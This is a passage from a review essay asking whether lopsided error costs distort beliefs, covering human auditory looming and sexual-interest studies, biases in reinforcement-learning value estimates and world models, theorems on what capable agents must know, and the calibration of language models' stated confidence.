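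Other tests have not found the expected error. Silva and colleagues had six listeners judge whether a burst of approaching white noise would pass them before or after a beep. The listeners were accurate on the whole, even when the noise stopped half a second early. The sample was tiny, but the result agrees with earlier work in which rising tones seemed to change more than falling ones but white noise showed no such difference.

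Merz, Förster and colleagues (2026), in *No error on the side of safety*, directly tested how listeners remember a tone's final loudness. Listeners heard a tone rise in loudness, as if approaching, or fall, as if receding. A quarter of a second later, they heard a second tone and said whether it matched the first one's final loudness. If perception leans towards safety, they should remember rising tones as ending louder than they did. In the first experiment, with 30 students, they remembered them as ending quieter. The second experiment, with 32 students, added steady tones to measure general errors in judging loudness. After the researchers subtracted these errors, the average shift for rising tones was 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, so listeners judged their final loudness almost exactly right. For falling tones the shift was −0.41, meaning that listeners remembered them as ending louder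 than they did.

Listeners still judged approaching and receding sounds differently, but the error was in the receding ones. Merz and colleagues suggest that listeners expect sounds to change at a typical speed and rely on this expectation more when a sound is receding, though they have not yet tested this difference. Their task measured remembered loudness, which a listener could get right while still expecting a car to arrive too soon. The dispute continues because recordings of brain activity in *Threat-related corticocortical connectivity elicited by rapid auditory looms* implicate frontal regions associated with threat and fear. Such activity could accompany either a distorted estimate or a cautious response.

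### Judging sexual interest

The theory's best-known example is that men overestimate women's sexual interest. In a typical study, a man and a woman talk, then each rates their own sexual interest and the other person's. Researchers count it as overperception if he rates her interest higher than she does. *Overperceiving desire, underestimating age* (Obrecht and Agrillo, 2026) reviews 83 studies of sexual misperception and reports that many have replicated the effect, including in Norway and Japan. However, men in long-term relationships tend to underestimate interest, and some researchers found no robust bias once they accounted for differences in sexual openness or past success with partners.

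The measure is questionable because it treats the woman's own rating as the truth. In one study that Obrecht and Agrillo describe, women with an average age of 42 rated other women's interest in a man higher than their own. If women understate their interest, some of the men's apparent errors may be accurate judgments.

Even if men do overestimate women's sexual interest, the harm of missed opportunities may not be the cause. Samara, Roth and Kret (2021), in *The Role of Emotion Projection, Sexual Desire, and Self-Rated Attractiveness*, discuss the possibility that people project their own interest onto a partner. *Instrumental Flirting* cites a meta-analysis by La France and colleagues in which men perceived more sexuality in both men and women than women did. A general tendency to see sexuality in others would explain this more easily than a bias that evolved to help heterosexual men find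 mates.

Age could help separate these explanations, but participants in the reviewed studies averaged 22.9 years old, and Obrecht and Agrillo found no attempt to replicate the effect specifically in people over 40. They also point out that error management could explain opposite results, since the bias might fade as men's fertility falls or persist because a false alarm still does little harm. Women's tendency to underestimate men's commitment fits the theory better, since it appeared in young women but not in women past menopause. However, older women also have more experience of relationships, which could explain the difference.

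Ratings of interest are closer to beliefs than guesses made for money, because participants gain nothing by rating too high. But a rating on a scale is not a probability, so it can't be checked for calibration. Researchers could instead ask men how likely a woman is to accept a date and then count how many women accept. To link any error to costs, they would also have to compare people who face different costs. Neuhoff's comparison of fitter and less fit listeners comes closest to this, but it measured when people responded. Efferson and colleagues set the costs themselves and found that people facing unequal costs chose differently from people facing equal ones, but did not ask for probabilities. The human evidence therefore shows that error costs change choices, but not that they have distorted beliefs.

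## Biased value estimates in simple reinforcement learners

Unlike a person, a simple reinforcement learner stores its value estimates as numbers that researchers can read directly. Researchers who build the learner's environment also know the true values, so they can measure bias by subtracting the true value from the estimate. These learners often learn wrong estimates, but most of the known causes are unrelated to lopsided error costs.

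### Learning more from good news than from bad

Consider a learner that keeps playing a slot machine, which pays 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The learner stores an estimate V of the average payout. After each play it moves V some fraction of the way towards the reward it received, and this fraction is its learning rate. Suppose the rate is a₊ after a good surprise and a₋ after a bad one. A win then raises V by a₊(1 − V), and a loss lowers it by a₋V. The estimate stops drifting when the expected rise equals the expected fall:

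p × a₊(1 − V) = (1 − p) × a₋V, which rearranges to V = a₊p / (a₊p + a₋(1 − p)).

If the two learning rates are equal, V settles at p. If the machine pays half the time and the learning rate for good news is three times the rate for bad news, V settles at 0.75. The odds V / (1 − V) equal p / (1 − p) multiplied by a₊ / a₋. The ratio of learning rates therefore inflates the estimate just as the class weights inflated the pneumonia scores of Caplin and colleagues.

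Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2025), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, proved a general version for any bounded reward. If the two rates shrink at a suitable pace and keep the same ratio, the estimate converges to an expectile, the number that minimises the average squared error when errors on one side count more than errors on the other. Elliott and colleagues fitted the same kind of loss to economic forecasters.

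Romero Pinto and Uchida (2023) explain in *Tonic dopamine and biases in value learning* that unequal learning rates also make a learner risk-sensitive, meaning that it treats a gamble and a sure payment differently even if they are worth the same on average. Suppose a gamble pays 10 or 0 with equal chance, and the learning rate is three times as high for bad news as for good news. The learner's estimate of the gamble settles at 2.5, so it prefers a certain 3 to a gamble worth 5 on average. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013) found in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* that a risk-sensitive learner fitted people's choices significantly better than a standard one.

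The estimate of 2.5 may not be a false belief. A learner with accurate probabilities might dislike disappointment, as in the economist Faruk Gul's theory of choice, which Bellini and colleagues build on. Or the learner might multiply the odds of losing by three, which gives a 75% chance of losing and the same value of 2.5. Bellini and colleagues prove that the two descriptions give the same number, so we can't tell from the value estimate which one is right.

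Biased estimates can combine to give accurate information about rewards. In distributional reinforcement learning, which Romero Pinto and Uchida also describe, a system keeps many estimates, each with a different ratio of learning rates. Together they recover the whole distribution of rewards.

In *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, Homma and Takezawa (2024) simulated learners that chose repeatedly between a riskier and a safer option, and let the two rates evolve for 5,000 generations. When the safer option gave more reward, the rate for bad news evolved to between 0.63 and 0.93, while the rate for good news stayed near its starting average of 0.5. When the riskier option gave more reward, the rate for bad news fell below 0.25 in most tasks. In each task one option was always better, so evolution could favour a learning rule biased towards it from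 the start. Learners that faced four tasks in a lifetime, at least one of which rewarded risk, evolved on average to learn more from good news.

Unequal learning rates can help even without such a lean. *Learning From Success or Failure* describes earlier work in which learners with unequal rates outperformed unbiased ones because their estimates for different actions were further apart. For example, if two machines pay 10% and 20% of the time, a learner that learns three times as fast from good news as from bad will estimate their values at 0.25 and 0.43. This widens the gap from 0.10 to 0.18, so a learner that chooses partly at random will pick the better machine more often. For machines that pay 80% and 90% of the time, the same rates shrink the gap to 0.04. Which bias is useful therefore depends on how common rewards are, even if all mistakes are equally bad.

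### A language model playing slot machines

Language models can learn from results listed in their prompt without changing their parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues tested this with Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024). The prompt described four casinos with two slot machines each, where a win paid 50 cents and a loss paid nothing. Claude made 96 choices in each of 50 runs, and the prompt listed the results so far.

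The researchers fitted the two-rate model to Claude's choices. The best fit had a learning rate of 0.87 for good surprises and 0.10 for bad ones, a stronger asymmetry than people show in the same task. By the formula above, a learner with these rates would on average value a machine that wins 25% of the time as if it won 74% of the time.

In a second task, the prompt also gave the result of the machine that Claude had not chosen. For that machine, the pattern reversed, and bad news had the higher learning rate. In a third task, some results came from choices that "someone else" had made, and the asymmetry disappeared for those results.

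Schubert and colleagues then trained small neural networks from scratch to win as much as possible across many slot-machine problems, an approach known as meta-reinforcement learning. The networks won more than either Claude or people and showed the same three patterns. This kind of training is known to produce nearly ideal Bayesian strategies. If a nearly ideal learner looks asymmetric when researchers fit two learning rates to its choices, the asymmetry may reflect a good strategy, such as staying with a machine that has won, rather than a false belief about the odds.

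The fitted learning rates are also uncertain. *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry* reports that the estimated asymmetry is consistently biased when researchers assume the wrong starting expectation, and Schubert and colleagues assumed that Claude started from the average reward. A habit of repeating earlier choices can also look like learning more from good news, although Homma and Takezawa still found the asymmetry in their simulations after allowing for this habit. Despite their paper's title, Schubert and colleagues did not ask Claude how likely each machine was to pay, so their study is weak evidence of belief distortion. It is no evidence that error costs caused a distortion, because the prizes were not lopsided.

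Later tests point to a different problem, too little exploration. *When Do We Need LLMs* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which language model agents had this problem on similar tasks. The agents were greedy, meaning they kept choosing whatever looked best so far, and they also favoured options that appeared often. Too little exploration can bias a learner's estimates even if the learner treats good and bad news alike.

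### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain remarked that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will never sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001) named this kind of learning the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. A learner that avoids an option after bad results gets no further results from it, so it never finds out whether it was just unlucky. If good luck makes the learner overestimate an option, it keeps choosing that option and soon corrects the mistake.

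Suppose a gamble pays +3 or −1 with equal chance, and the alternative is a safe 0. The learner keeps a plain average of its results and abandons the gamble for good once that average turns negative. Let q be the probability that this ever happens. Half of all learners lose the first round and quit at once. The others have a total of 3, which must fall by four points before it turns negative. Because the total falls by only one point at a time, the chance of that is q⁴. Therefore

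q = ½ + ½q⁴, which gives q ≈ 0.54.

So about 54% of learners abandon a gamble that is worth +1 a round. The rest keep playing, and their estimates approach +1. The average final estimate across all learners is about −0.05, even though each learner correctly averaged all the outcomes it saw.

Error management theory would predict the opposite bias: a learner should be too willing to play, because missing a win forgoes 3 while playing and losing loses only 1. The effect also occurs with equal stakes. If the gamble returns +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise, two-thirds of learners eventually abandon it.

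Making learners in the first example play five rounds before they may quit reduces the share who ever abandon the gamble to about 22%. Slower learning also helps, but Denrell and March point out that it makes learners persist longer with options that really are bad. In Homma and Takezawa's simulations, learners whose learning rates had not yet evolved chose the safer option between 9% and 63% of the time, even though the riskier one paid more.

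The bias can appear even if a learner never gives up an option completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) describes a learner that samples an option twice, then takes ten more samples if the first two average above zero and only one more if they do not. The payoffs have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, yet the final averages have a mean of −0.14, and 59% of them are negative. If the first two samples average +1, ten more bring the expected average down to +1/6, but if they average −1, one more brings it up only to −2/3. If the learner instead sampled more after a bad start, the bias would be positive.

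Denrell also considers Bayesian learners, who account for how much evidence they have. Most of them still end up with estimates below the average value of the options they are learning about, but a minority end up far enough above it that beliefs are unbiased on average. A population's beliefs may therefore be calibrated even when most of its learners are too pessimistic.

#### A walker who has to learn the odds

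*Rationally Biased Learning* (De Lara, 2017) adds error costs to this kind of model. It starts from Haselton and Nettle's example of a snake in the grass, but the walker does not know how common snakes are. The walker can cross the grass or take a detour, and learns whether a snake was there only by crossing. This walker updates by Bayes' rule and weighs the future value of information against the risk of a bite, unlike the learner who quits at the first negative average.

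The walker's best strategy is to keep crossing until the evidence looks bad enough, then take the detour from then on. The walker can switch only after meeting a snake. Suppose a detour carries a loss of 1, a bite a loss of 10 and a safe crossing no loss, so that the decision threshold is a 10% chance of a snake. De Lara proves that any walker who stops crossing estimates the chance of a snake at 10% or more. If the true chance is 5%, every walker who stops believes that snakes are at least twice as common as they are.

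The error costs matter here because they determine when the walker stops getting evidence. Higher costs do not necessarily inflate its beliefs more. If the penalty for a bite is 100, the threshold falls to 0.01, and the walker can stop with a much lower estimate. The walker may also be well calibrated overall. If its starting beliefs match the places it visits, the chance of a snake averages 12% across the places it abandons at an estimate of 12%. The overestimate appears when an observer looks only at the places that are in fact fairly safe.

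### Overestimation in Q-learning

Q-learning, one of the standard methods of reinforcement learning, produces a bias in the opposite direction. The learner stores a value estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. After an action leads to a reward r and a new state s′, it moves the estimate towards

r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The trouble comes from taking the highest estimate. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal chance. The higher of the two is +1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise, so it averages +0.5 even though neither estimate is biased.

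The overestimate usually grows with the number of actions. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, consider equally good actions whose estimates have errors spread evenly between −1 and 1. With m actions, the highest estimate is too high by (m − 1) / (m + 1) on average, which is 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten. They also prove that, whatever the source of the errors, the highest estimate must be too high if the actions are equally good and their estimates are right on average across the actions but not all correct.

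The remedy, double Q-learning, uses two sets of estimates learned from different experience. The learner uses one set to pick the action that looks best and the other to estimate that action's value. In the example with two actions, the second set's errors are independent of the choice, so the average error falls from +0.5 to 0.

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested the idea on Atari video games with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. They compared its value estimates with the rewards that its best learned strategy earned. The estimates were consistently too high, sometimes vastly, and in two games with extreme overestimation, scores dropped as the overestimation began. Their modified version, Double DQN, produced more accurate estimates and scored much higher on several games.

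Double DQN still had some bias because it takes its second set of estimates from an older copy of the same network, which shares many of its errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) trained two sets of estimates on different samples of experience and made each learn from the other. The method reduced overestimation further and beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 games.

Overestimates may also last longer than underestimates. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, derived separate limits on how slowly each can fade, and the limit for overestimates can be slower. These are worst-case limits, so overestimates need not last longer in every run, though Lee constructs examples in which they do.

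Overestimation of this kind doesn't require some errors to be worse than others, and it doesn't usefully steer the learner towards the less harmful mistake. Designers sometimes make a learner optimistic about actions it has rarely tried, so that it explores them. Van Hasselt and colleagues distinguish this deliberate optimism from the bias in Q-learning, which appears only after learning and can affect actions the learner has no reason to explore.

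The hot stove effect and Q-learning's bias can occur in the same learner. Disappointing results tend to correct an overestimate when the learner acts on it, but if the learner uses the overestimate to update the value of an earlier state, the error spreads before any result can correct it.

### Pessimism by design

An offline reinforcement learner works from a fixed set of past records, such as the treatments that doctors chose, so it cannot even correct its value estimates by acting on them. If a rarely used action happened to turn out well in those records, the learner may rate it best and continue to do so.

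A common solution is to subtract more from an estimate when it rests on less evidence. For example, if action A averaged 5 over 100 trials and action B averaged 6 over two, the method might subtract 4 divided by the square root of the number of trials. A then scores 4.6 and B about 3.2, so the learner prefers A. *The Efficacy of Pessimism in Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2022) analyses an algorithm whose value estimate stays at or below the true value of the strategy it learns. The upper bound on the gap between that strategy and the best one shrinks as the data grow.

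This is the closest engineering counterpart to error management. An overestimate of a poorly tested action can make the learner choose it and fail, while an underestimate usually leaves the learner with an action that has a good record. Designers respond by lowering the estimates themselves. But the 3.2 for action B is a cautious lower limit on what B would earn, not the method's best guess.

Karimpanal, Le and colleagues (2021) argue in *Balanced Q-learning* that either overestimation or underestimation can help, depending on the task. Their algorithm mixes an optimistic target with a pessimistic one and adjusts the mixture as it learns.

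### What penalties change

Designers can also alter the reward itself. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to do this without changing which strategy is best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the learner moves from s to s′. Over a whole episode the intermediate terms cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total addition is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This total is the same for every strategy, so their ranking doesn't change.

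For example, let a robot's potential be minus its distance from a door in metres, and let γ be 1. A robot that starts 5 metres away earns 5 extra points on any route to the door. Pacing back and forth earns no extra points, because each step away cancels a step forward. If the designer rewarded steps towards the door and ignored steps away, the robot could earn more by pacing than by arriving. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other kind of bonus or penalty for moving between states is safe in every environment.

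Potential-based shaping shifts each of the learner's value estimates by −Φ(s). But the shift is the same for every action in a state, and anyone who knows the potential Φ can undo it.

Most penalties for mistakes are not potential-based, including those used to train language models to abstain. Suppose a robot gets 10 points for reaching the door, and each step loses it half a point. It can take four steps through a narrow gap, with a 10% chance of scratching a table, or take an eight-step detour. The detour is worth 6 points. The gap is worth 8 points minus a tenth of the penalty for a scratch, so any penalty above 20 points makes the detour better.

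If a scratch does 5 points of harm but the designer sets the penalty at 30, the robot takes the detour. Based on the real harm, the gap is worth 7.5 points, so the robot gives up 1.5 points per trip on average. Yet it may have no false beliefs. Its value estimates of 5 for the gap and 6 for the detour correctly predict the penalised reward, and a learned model of its surroundings could still put the chance of a scratch at the true 10%. The robot is too cautious by the owner's standards because the designer set the penalty too high.

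### Which biases need lopsided costs

| Source of bias | Effect on value estimates | Role of unequal error costs |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal learning rates | Up or down, depending on which rate is higher | Not needed |
| Abandoning options after bad luck | Down | Not needed, though costs affect when the learner quits |
| Taking the highest of several noisy estimates | Up | Not needed |
| Pessimism in offline learning | Down, by design | Designers add it because overestimates do more harm |
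| Penalties added to the reward | None, if the estimate is of the penalised reward | The penalty is itself an unequal cost |

A penalty can still distort a learner's estimate of the odds indirectly, by changing how much evidence it collects. Suppose the loss in the hot stove gamble rises from 1 to 1.5. The gamble still gains an average of 0.75 a round, but the share of learners who eventually abandon it rises from 54% to 62%. If each learner estimates the chance of losing from the results it has seen, the average estimate rises from about 76% to 78%, while the true chance remains 50%. The heavier penalty therefore adds about 2 percentage points to an existing error of about 26 points.

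## World models trained to earn reward

Some AI systems contain a world model, which predicts what will happen next or what an action would lead to, and a planner, which uses those predictions to choose actions. A value estimate combines how likely an outcome is with how good or bad it is, but a world model can keep the two separate. Researchers can then compare the probability it gives an event with how often the event happens, which makes distorted beliefs easy to detect.

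Engineers usually train a world model to make its predictions match what happened. They can also train it to improve the choices a planner makes with it. With the second method, error costs can shape the model's predictions even if the planner already uses the right decision threshold.

### Training forecasts through decisions

Suppose a farmer has a forecasting model that gives the same probability of frost for two fields, and a planner that uses this forecast to decide which fields to cover. Frost strikes the valley field on 30% of nights and the hill field on 2%, an average of 16%. Covering a field on a frost-free night wastes 1 unit. A missed frost loses 4 units in the valley and 1 on the hill, so the planner covers the valley if the forecast is at least 20% and the hill if it is at least 50%.

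| Forecast for both fields | Valley | Hill | Expected loss per night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | Leave | Leave | 1.22 |
| 20% to just under 50% | Cover | Leave | 0.72 |
| 50% or more | Cover | Cover | 1.68 |

A model fitted to data would forecast 16%, which matches the average frequency but leaves the valley unprotected. Training through decisions would push the forecast above 20%. The unequal losses cause this distortion towards the error that loses less. If a missed frost lost only 1 unit in the valley too, both thresholds would be 50% and the 16% forecast would already give the best decisions. A model that could tell the fields apart would not need the distortion either, because forecasts of 30% and 2% also reduce the loss to 0.72. The example is therefore consistent with McKay and Efferson's view that unequal losses distort beliefs only when something prevents accurate ones.

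Engineers call this kind of training decision-focused learning. Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe (2018), in *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline*, extended it to choices among separate options, such as which advertising channels to buy. Let ω be a parameter of the forecasting model, θ the forecast, x the decision and f the value of that decision under the true conditions. The chain rule of calculus gives

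df/dω = (df/dx) × (dx/dθ) × (dθ/dω).

For the farmer, the first factor is the gain from covering more of a field, the second is how much more the planner covers when the forecast rises, and the third is how much the forecast rises when the parameter changes. The second factor is zero almost everywhere, because the planner's choice stays the same until the forecast reaches a threshold and then jumps, so training gets no signal. Wilder and colleagues solve this by letting the planner choose fractions during training, such as covering 40% of a field. For some problems they also add a small penalty on the squared size of the decision, which makes the choice change smoothly with the forecast. After training, the planner chooses only whole options again.

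They compared networks trained this way with identical networks trained for accuracy. In one test, the planner picked 10 of 100 advertising channels to reach as many of 500 simulated customers as possible. With single-layer networks, the planner reached about 73 customers after decision-focused training and about 46 after training for accuracy, even though the decision-focused forecasts had 17 times the mean squared error. Most channels would reach fewer than one customer on average, but the decision-focused network predicted at least 13 for every channel. It still ranked the channels well, with a squared correlation of 0.94 between predicted and true reach.

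That inflation is not error management, because the planner always bought ten channels and exaggerating all of them did no harm. A random forest, another type of model, had the most accurate forecasts and reached about 72 customers, so the distortion had almost no advantage over accuracy when accuracy was achievable. The distortion was more useful on real data with less informative inputs. When the planner picked ten films to feature as many different actors as possible, the best decision-focused network covered about 30 actors, compared with about 23 for the best network trained for accuracy.

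Liu's later tutorial, *Decision-Focused Learning* (2026), helps to explain both results. It describes a driver choosing between a route with a known cost and one whose cost depends on conditions. A line that predicts the second route's cost poorly can still cross the known cost at the right point, and so lead to better choices than the best-fitting line. Liu reports that decision-focused training can do better when the forecasting model is too simple to capture the true relationship. When the model can capture it, fitting to data can be more efficient, because decisions discard much of the information in the data. In many applications engineers still forecast first and optimise afterwards, according to *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026).

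### Getting only the value right

Reinforcement learning has a similar idea called value equivalence, which Grimm (2020) introduced in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Two models are value equivalent for a chosen set of policies (rules for picking actions) and value functions if they produce the same updates to a learner's value estimates. Each update adds the immediate reward to the expected value of the next state, so a model's predictions of the next state only have to give the right expected value.

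For example, suppose a delivery drone has a 40% chance of arriving on time, a 25% chance of arriving late and a 35% chance of being lost. If these outcomes are worth 10, 4 and 0, the flight is worth 5 on average. A model that predicts a 50% chance of arriving on time and a 50% chance of loss also gives an average of 5, although it overstates the risk of loss by 15 percentage points. If a second task makes late deliveries worth 10 as well, the true average rises to 6.5 but the model still gives 5. With three possible outcomes, only the true probabilities give the right average on both of these tasks. Extra goals had a similar effect on perception in simulations by Berke and colleagues.

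Value equivalence allows false probabilities but doesn't favor errors in either direction. The drone's model could just as well understate the risk of loss, by predicting more late arrivals and fewer on-time ones.

Grimm argues that the principle underlies the success of MuZero, an algorithm that plans with a learned model. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) later found that even the model's value estimates were unreliable for policies it had not met in training. The algorithm partly avoids this problem by directing its search towards actions for which the model is more accurate. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proved that the usual training losses of this kind are "uncalibrated", meaning that minimising them does not always recover the correct model and value function. This differs from the sense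 of calibration in which stated probabilities match frequencies. The paper also proposed corrections to the losses.

### Optimism about luck

Some methods choose an agent's actions by assuming that it succeeded and inferring which actions it probably took. If chance affects the outcome, the same calculation also implies that the agent was probably lucky. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) explains that an agent using this calculation may take extreme risks for a small chance of high reward.

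*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the formula for an action's value as

r + T × ln E[exp(V / T)],

where r is the immediate reward, V is the value of the next state, E is the average over chance events and T is a constant that controls how strongly rewards count. Suppose a free ticket pays 4 with probability 10% and otherwise nothing, and T is 1. The ticket is worth 0.4 on average, but the formula gives 1.85, so the agent prefers it to a certain 1. The calculation has multiplied the odds of winning by e⁴, or about 55, which raises the probability from 10% to 86%. A 10% chance of losing 4 would shrink to 0.2%. This bias is the opposite of a smoke alarm's, because the worse an accident is, the less likely it seems.

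The 86% figure is the probability that the ticket won given that the agent succeeded, so using it as a forecast is a mistake. The usual remedy is to fix the probabilities of chance events at their true values and infer only the actions.

#### A world model that learned to be optimistic

In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) trained a world model and a policy on a single objective, which favours simulated episodes that earn high reward and look realistic to a classifier trained to tell real events from simulated ones. They proved that when chance affects events, the best model under this objective is inaccurate. It multiplies the true probability of each possible episode by the total reward earned in it, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, if 20% of trips end in an accident and earn 1 point, while the rest earn 10, the model would estimate the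 chance of an accident at about 2.4%.

In a simulated 10-by-10 grid, random disturbances pushed the agent in every direction with equal probability, but the trained model predicted that they would mostly push it towards the goal. The agent still learned the real task faster than a Q-learner with an accurate model. The researchers attribute this to the trained model's optimism, which they say made exploration easier. In a simulated robot task, the model predicted that a puck would slide towards the robot's arm before the arm touched it.

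The full method corrects for this optimism by lowering the reward for simulated events that are unlikely in reality. The policy's estimated performance then stays below its true performance, even though the world model's forecasts are too optimistic. In the robot tasks, however, Eysenbach and colleagues left this correction out of the policy's training because it discouraged exploration. The simplified method roughly matched a standard one on three locomotion tasks and beat it on four manipulation tasks.

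These results are direct evidence that training for reward can distort a world model's probabilities. The distortion arises because the objective rewards the model for favourable predictions, and it can occur even when no error is worse than another. Some engineers now add this bias deliberately. In *Optimistic World Models*, Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict higher-reward outcomes and reported that their agents learned from less experience and earned more reward than the unmodified versions.

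#### Asking a sequence model for a high score

A related problem affects Decision Transformer, a method that trains a sequence model on past episodes to predict which action came next, given the total reward that followed. To use the model, an engineer sets a high total reward as the target and carries out the actions the model predicts. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows how this fails when some past successes were lucky.

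In their simplest example, the first action always earns 1. The second earns 1 half the time and loses 6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5. The third action is an even worse gamble. If past players chose at random, two-thirds of the episodes that earned exactly 1 came from the first action and one-third from the second. A model asked for a total of 1 therefore picks the second action a third of the time and averages about −0.17. More data would not help, because the model has already learned these proportions correctly.

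Paster and colleagues found the same problem in a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048. Decision Transformer won about 60% of games, and increasing its training data from 250,000 to 5 million frames did not improve its win rate. They proved that the method reliably achieves a requested result only if knowing the result would not change the probabilities of chance events. As a remedy, they grouped past episodes by the player's behaviour, so that lucky and unlucky episodes fell in the same group, and requested a high group average instead. This won up to about 80% of games.

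*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, equates this failure with the optimism in control as inference. However, Decision Transformer predicts actions and does not have to forecast chance events. It gambles as if it expected good luck, but the experiments do not show that it represents a false probability of winning. Lopsided costs do not explain the gambling, since a loss of 6 against a gain of 1 should have made the model more cautious.

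### What a competent agent must have learned

Several theorems limit how wrong a capable agent's knowledge can be. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a single decision, has one fixed utility function and cannot affect the environment. The environment can change in many ways, such as when someone fixes the value of a variable, and the agent knows which change has occurred. The paper assumes that the agent chooses almost optimally after every such change, and that the best choice depends on the environment.

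Under these conditions, for almost all decision problems, an observer could use the agent's choices alone to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the agent's utility. The errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to the agent's regret (the utility it loses compared with the best policy), as long as the regret is small.

The walker in the grass shows how this can work with only one cost ratio. Suppose a missed snake does 9 units of harm and a needless jump does 1, so the walker should jump when the chance of a snake is above 10%. The true chance is 4%. Someone then tells the walker that, with probability m, a prankster has put a snake in the grass. The total chance is now m + (1 − m) × 0.04, which reaches 10% when m is 6.25%. A walker who thought the original chance was 7% would start jumping when m reached only 3.2%, where jumping does an average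 of 0.29 units more harm than staying put. If a walker's choices never do more than 0.05 units of avoidable harm on average for any m, its estimate must be within about half a percentage point of 4%.

Without such changes, the walker's choice to stay put would show only that its estimate was below 10%. But even the full range of changes cannot distinguish an accurate walker from the distorted one described earlier, who multiplies the final odds by nine and uses a threshold of 50%, because the two make the same choice for every m. The theorem therefore shows that the agent's choices contain accurate information, but not that its internal probabilities are accurate.

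#### Many goals instead of many environments

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. They assume a finite environment that the agent can fully observe, with unchanging probabilities and every state reachable from every other. For any goal with up to n steps, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. An observer can then estimate the probability P of any transition between states with an error of at most

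√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The observer offers the agent either-or goals, such as making a transition happen at most k times in n attempts or more than k times. The value of k at which the agent switches from one option to the other shows how likely the transition is.

For n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 4.5 percentage points for a transition with a probability of 10%. For a transition with a probability of 0.1%, it is about 0.47 points, nearly five times the probability. Error management predicts the largest exaggeration for rare disasters, and the bound would allow such a disaster to appear several times as likely as it is.

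The theorem gives no useful bound when n is 1. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can pursue immediate results optimally without its policy revealing anything precise about the transition probabilities. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about a language model trained only to answer single questions. They state that their method recovers the environment's true dynamics, not the subjective model the agent uses to choose. Recovering the subjective model would require also assuming that the agent acts almost optimally by that model.

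An agent trained for a single reward function may not satisfy the assumption about goals. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that an optimal policy for one reward function contains n log m bits of information about the environment, where n is now the number of states and m is the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. A complete model of an environment that size can require 1,900 probabilities, so the policy leaves most of them undetermined.

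#### Extensions in 2026

The 2025 theorem assumed that the agent never acts at random and sees the whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both assumptions and showed that less general agents must also contain a model. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) weakened the requirement that the agent be competent at every goal. Richens and colleagues had already found in simulations that they could recover accurate models from agents that failed some goals completely, if average performance was good. Nayebi proved a version of this result for average regret.

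One part of the new bound shrinks as the goals get longer, but another part, proportional to the average regret, does not. The bound also limits only the average error over all transitions, so the error about one rare event could still be large.

Nayebi stresses that such theorems can only show that an agent must make the distinctions its tasks test. Training with a single cost ratio does not test whether an agent has inflated a probability or lowered its threshold, so these theorems do not rule out distorted beliefs in an agent trained this way. Varying the costs would penalise the inflated probability only if the agent could not learn a separate threshold for each cost ratio.

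## Training language models to state their confidence

Developers can make a language model's reward depend on the confidence it states with its answer, such as 80%. However, most reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, whatever the stated confidence.

### Rewards for correct answers alone

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used this simple reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires the model to combine facts from two paragraphs, which are mixed with irrelevant ones. For some questions, the researchers removed one or both of the paragraphs it needed. After training, they asked the model for answers and its confidence in them on HotpotQA and six other question sets covering areas such as general knowledge, mathematics and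 science.

On HotpotQA, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and expected calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On the other six datasets, accuracy hardly changed (53.3% before training and 53.9% after), while calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

A general rise in confidence can explain both results. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, the model's average confidence rose from about 93% before training to almost 100% afterwards, on both familiar and unfamiliar questions. Calibration improved on HotpotQA only because accuracy rose more than confidence did.

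The trained model's stated confidence also did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.50, the same as guessing. But the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its HotpotQA answers had an AUROC of 0.72, so they contained information about its chance of being right that its stated confidence did not reflect.

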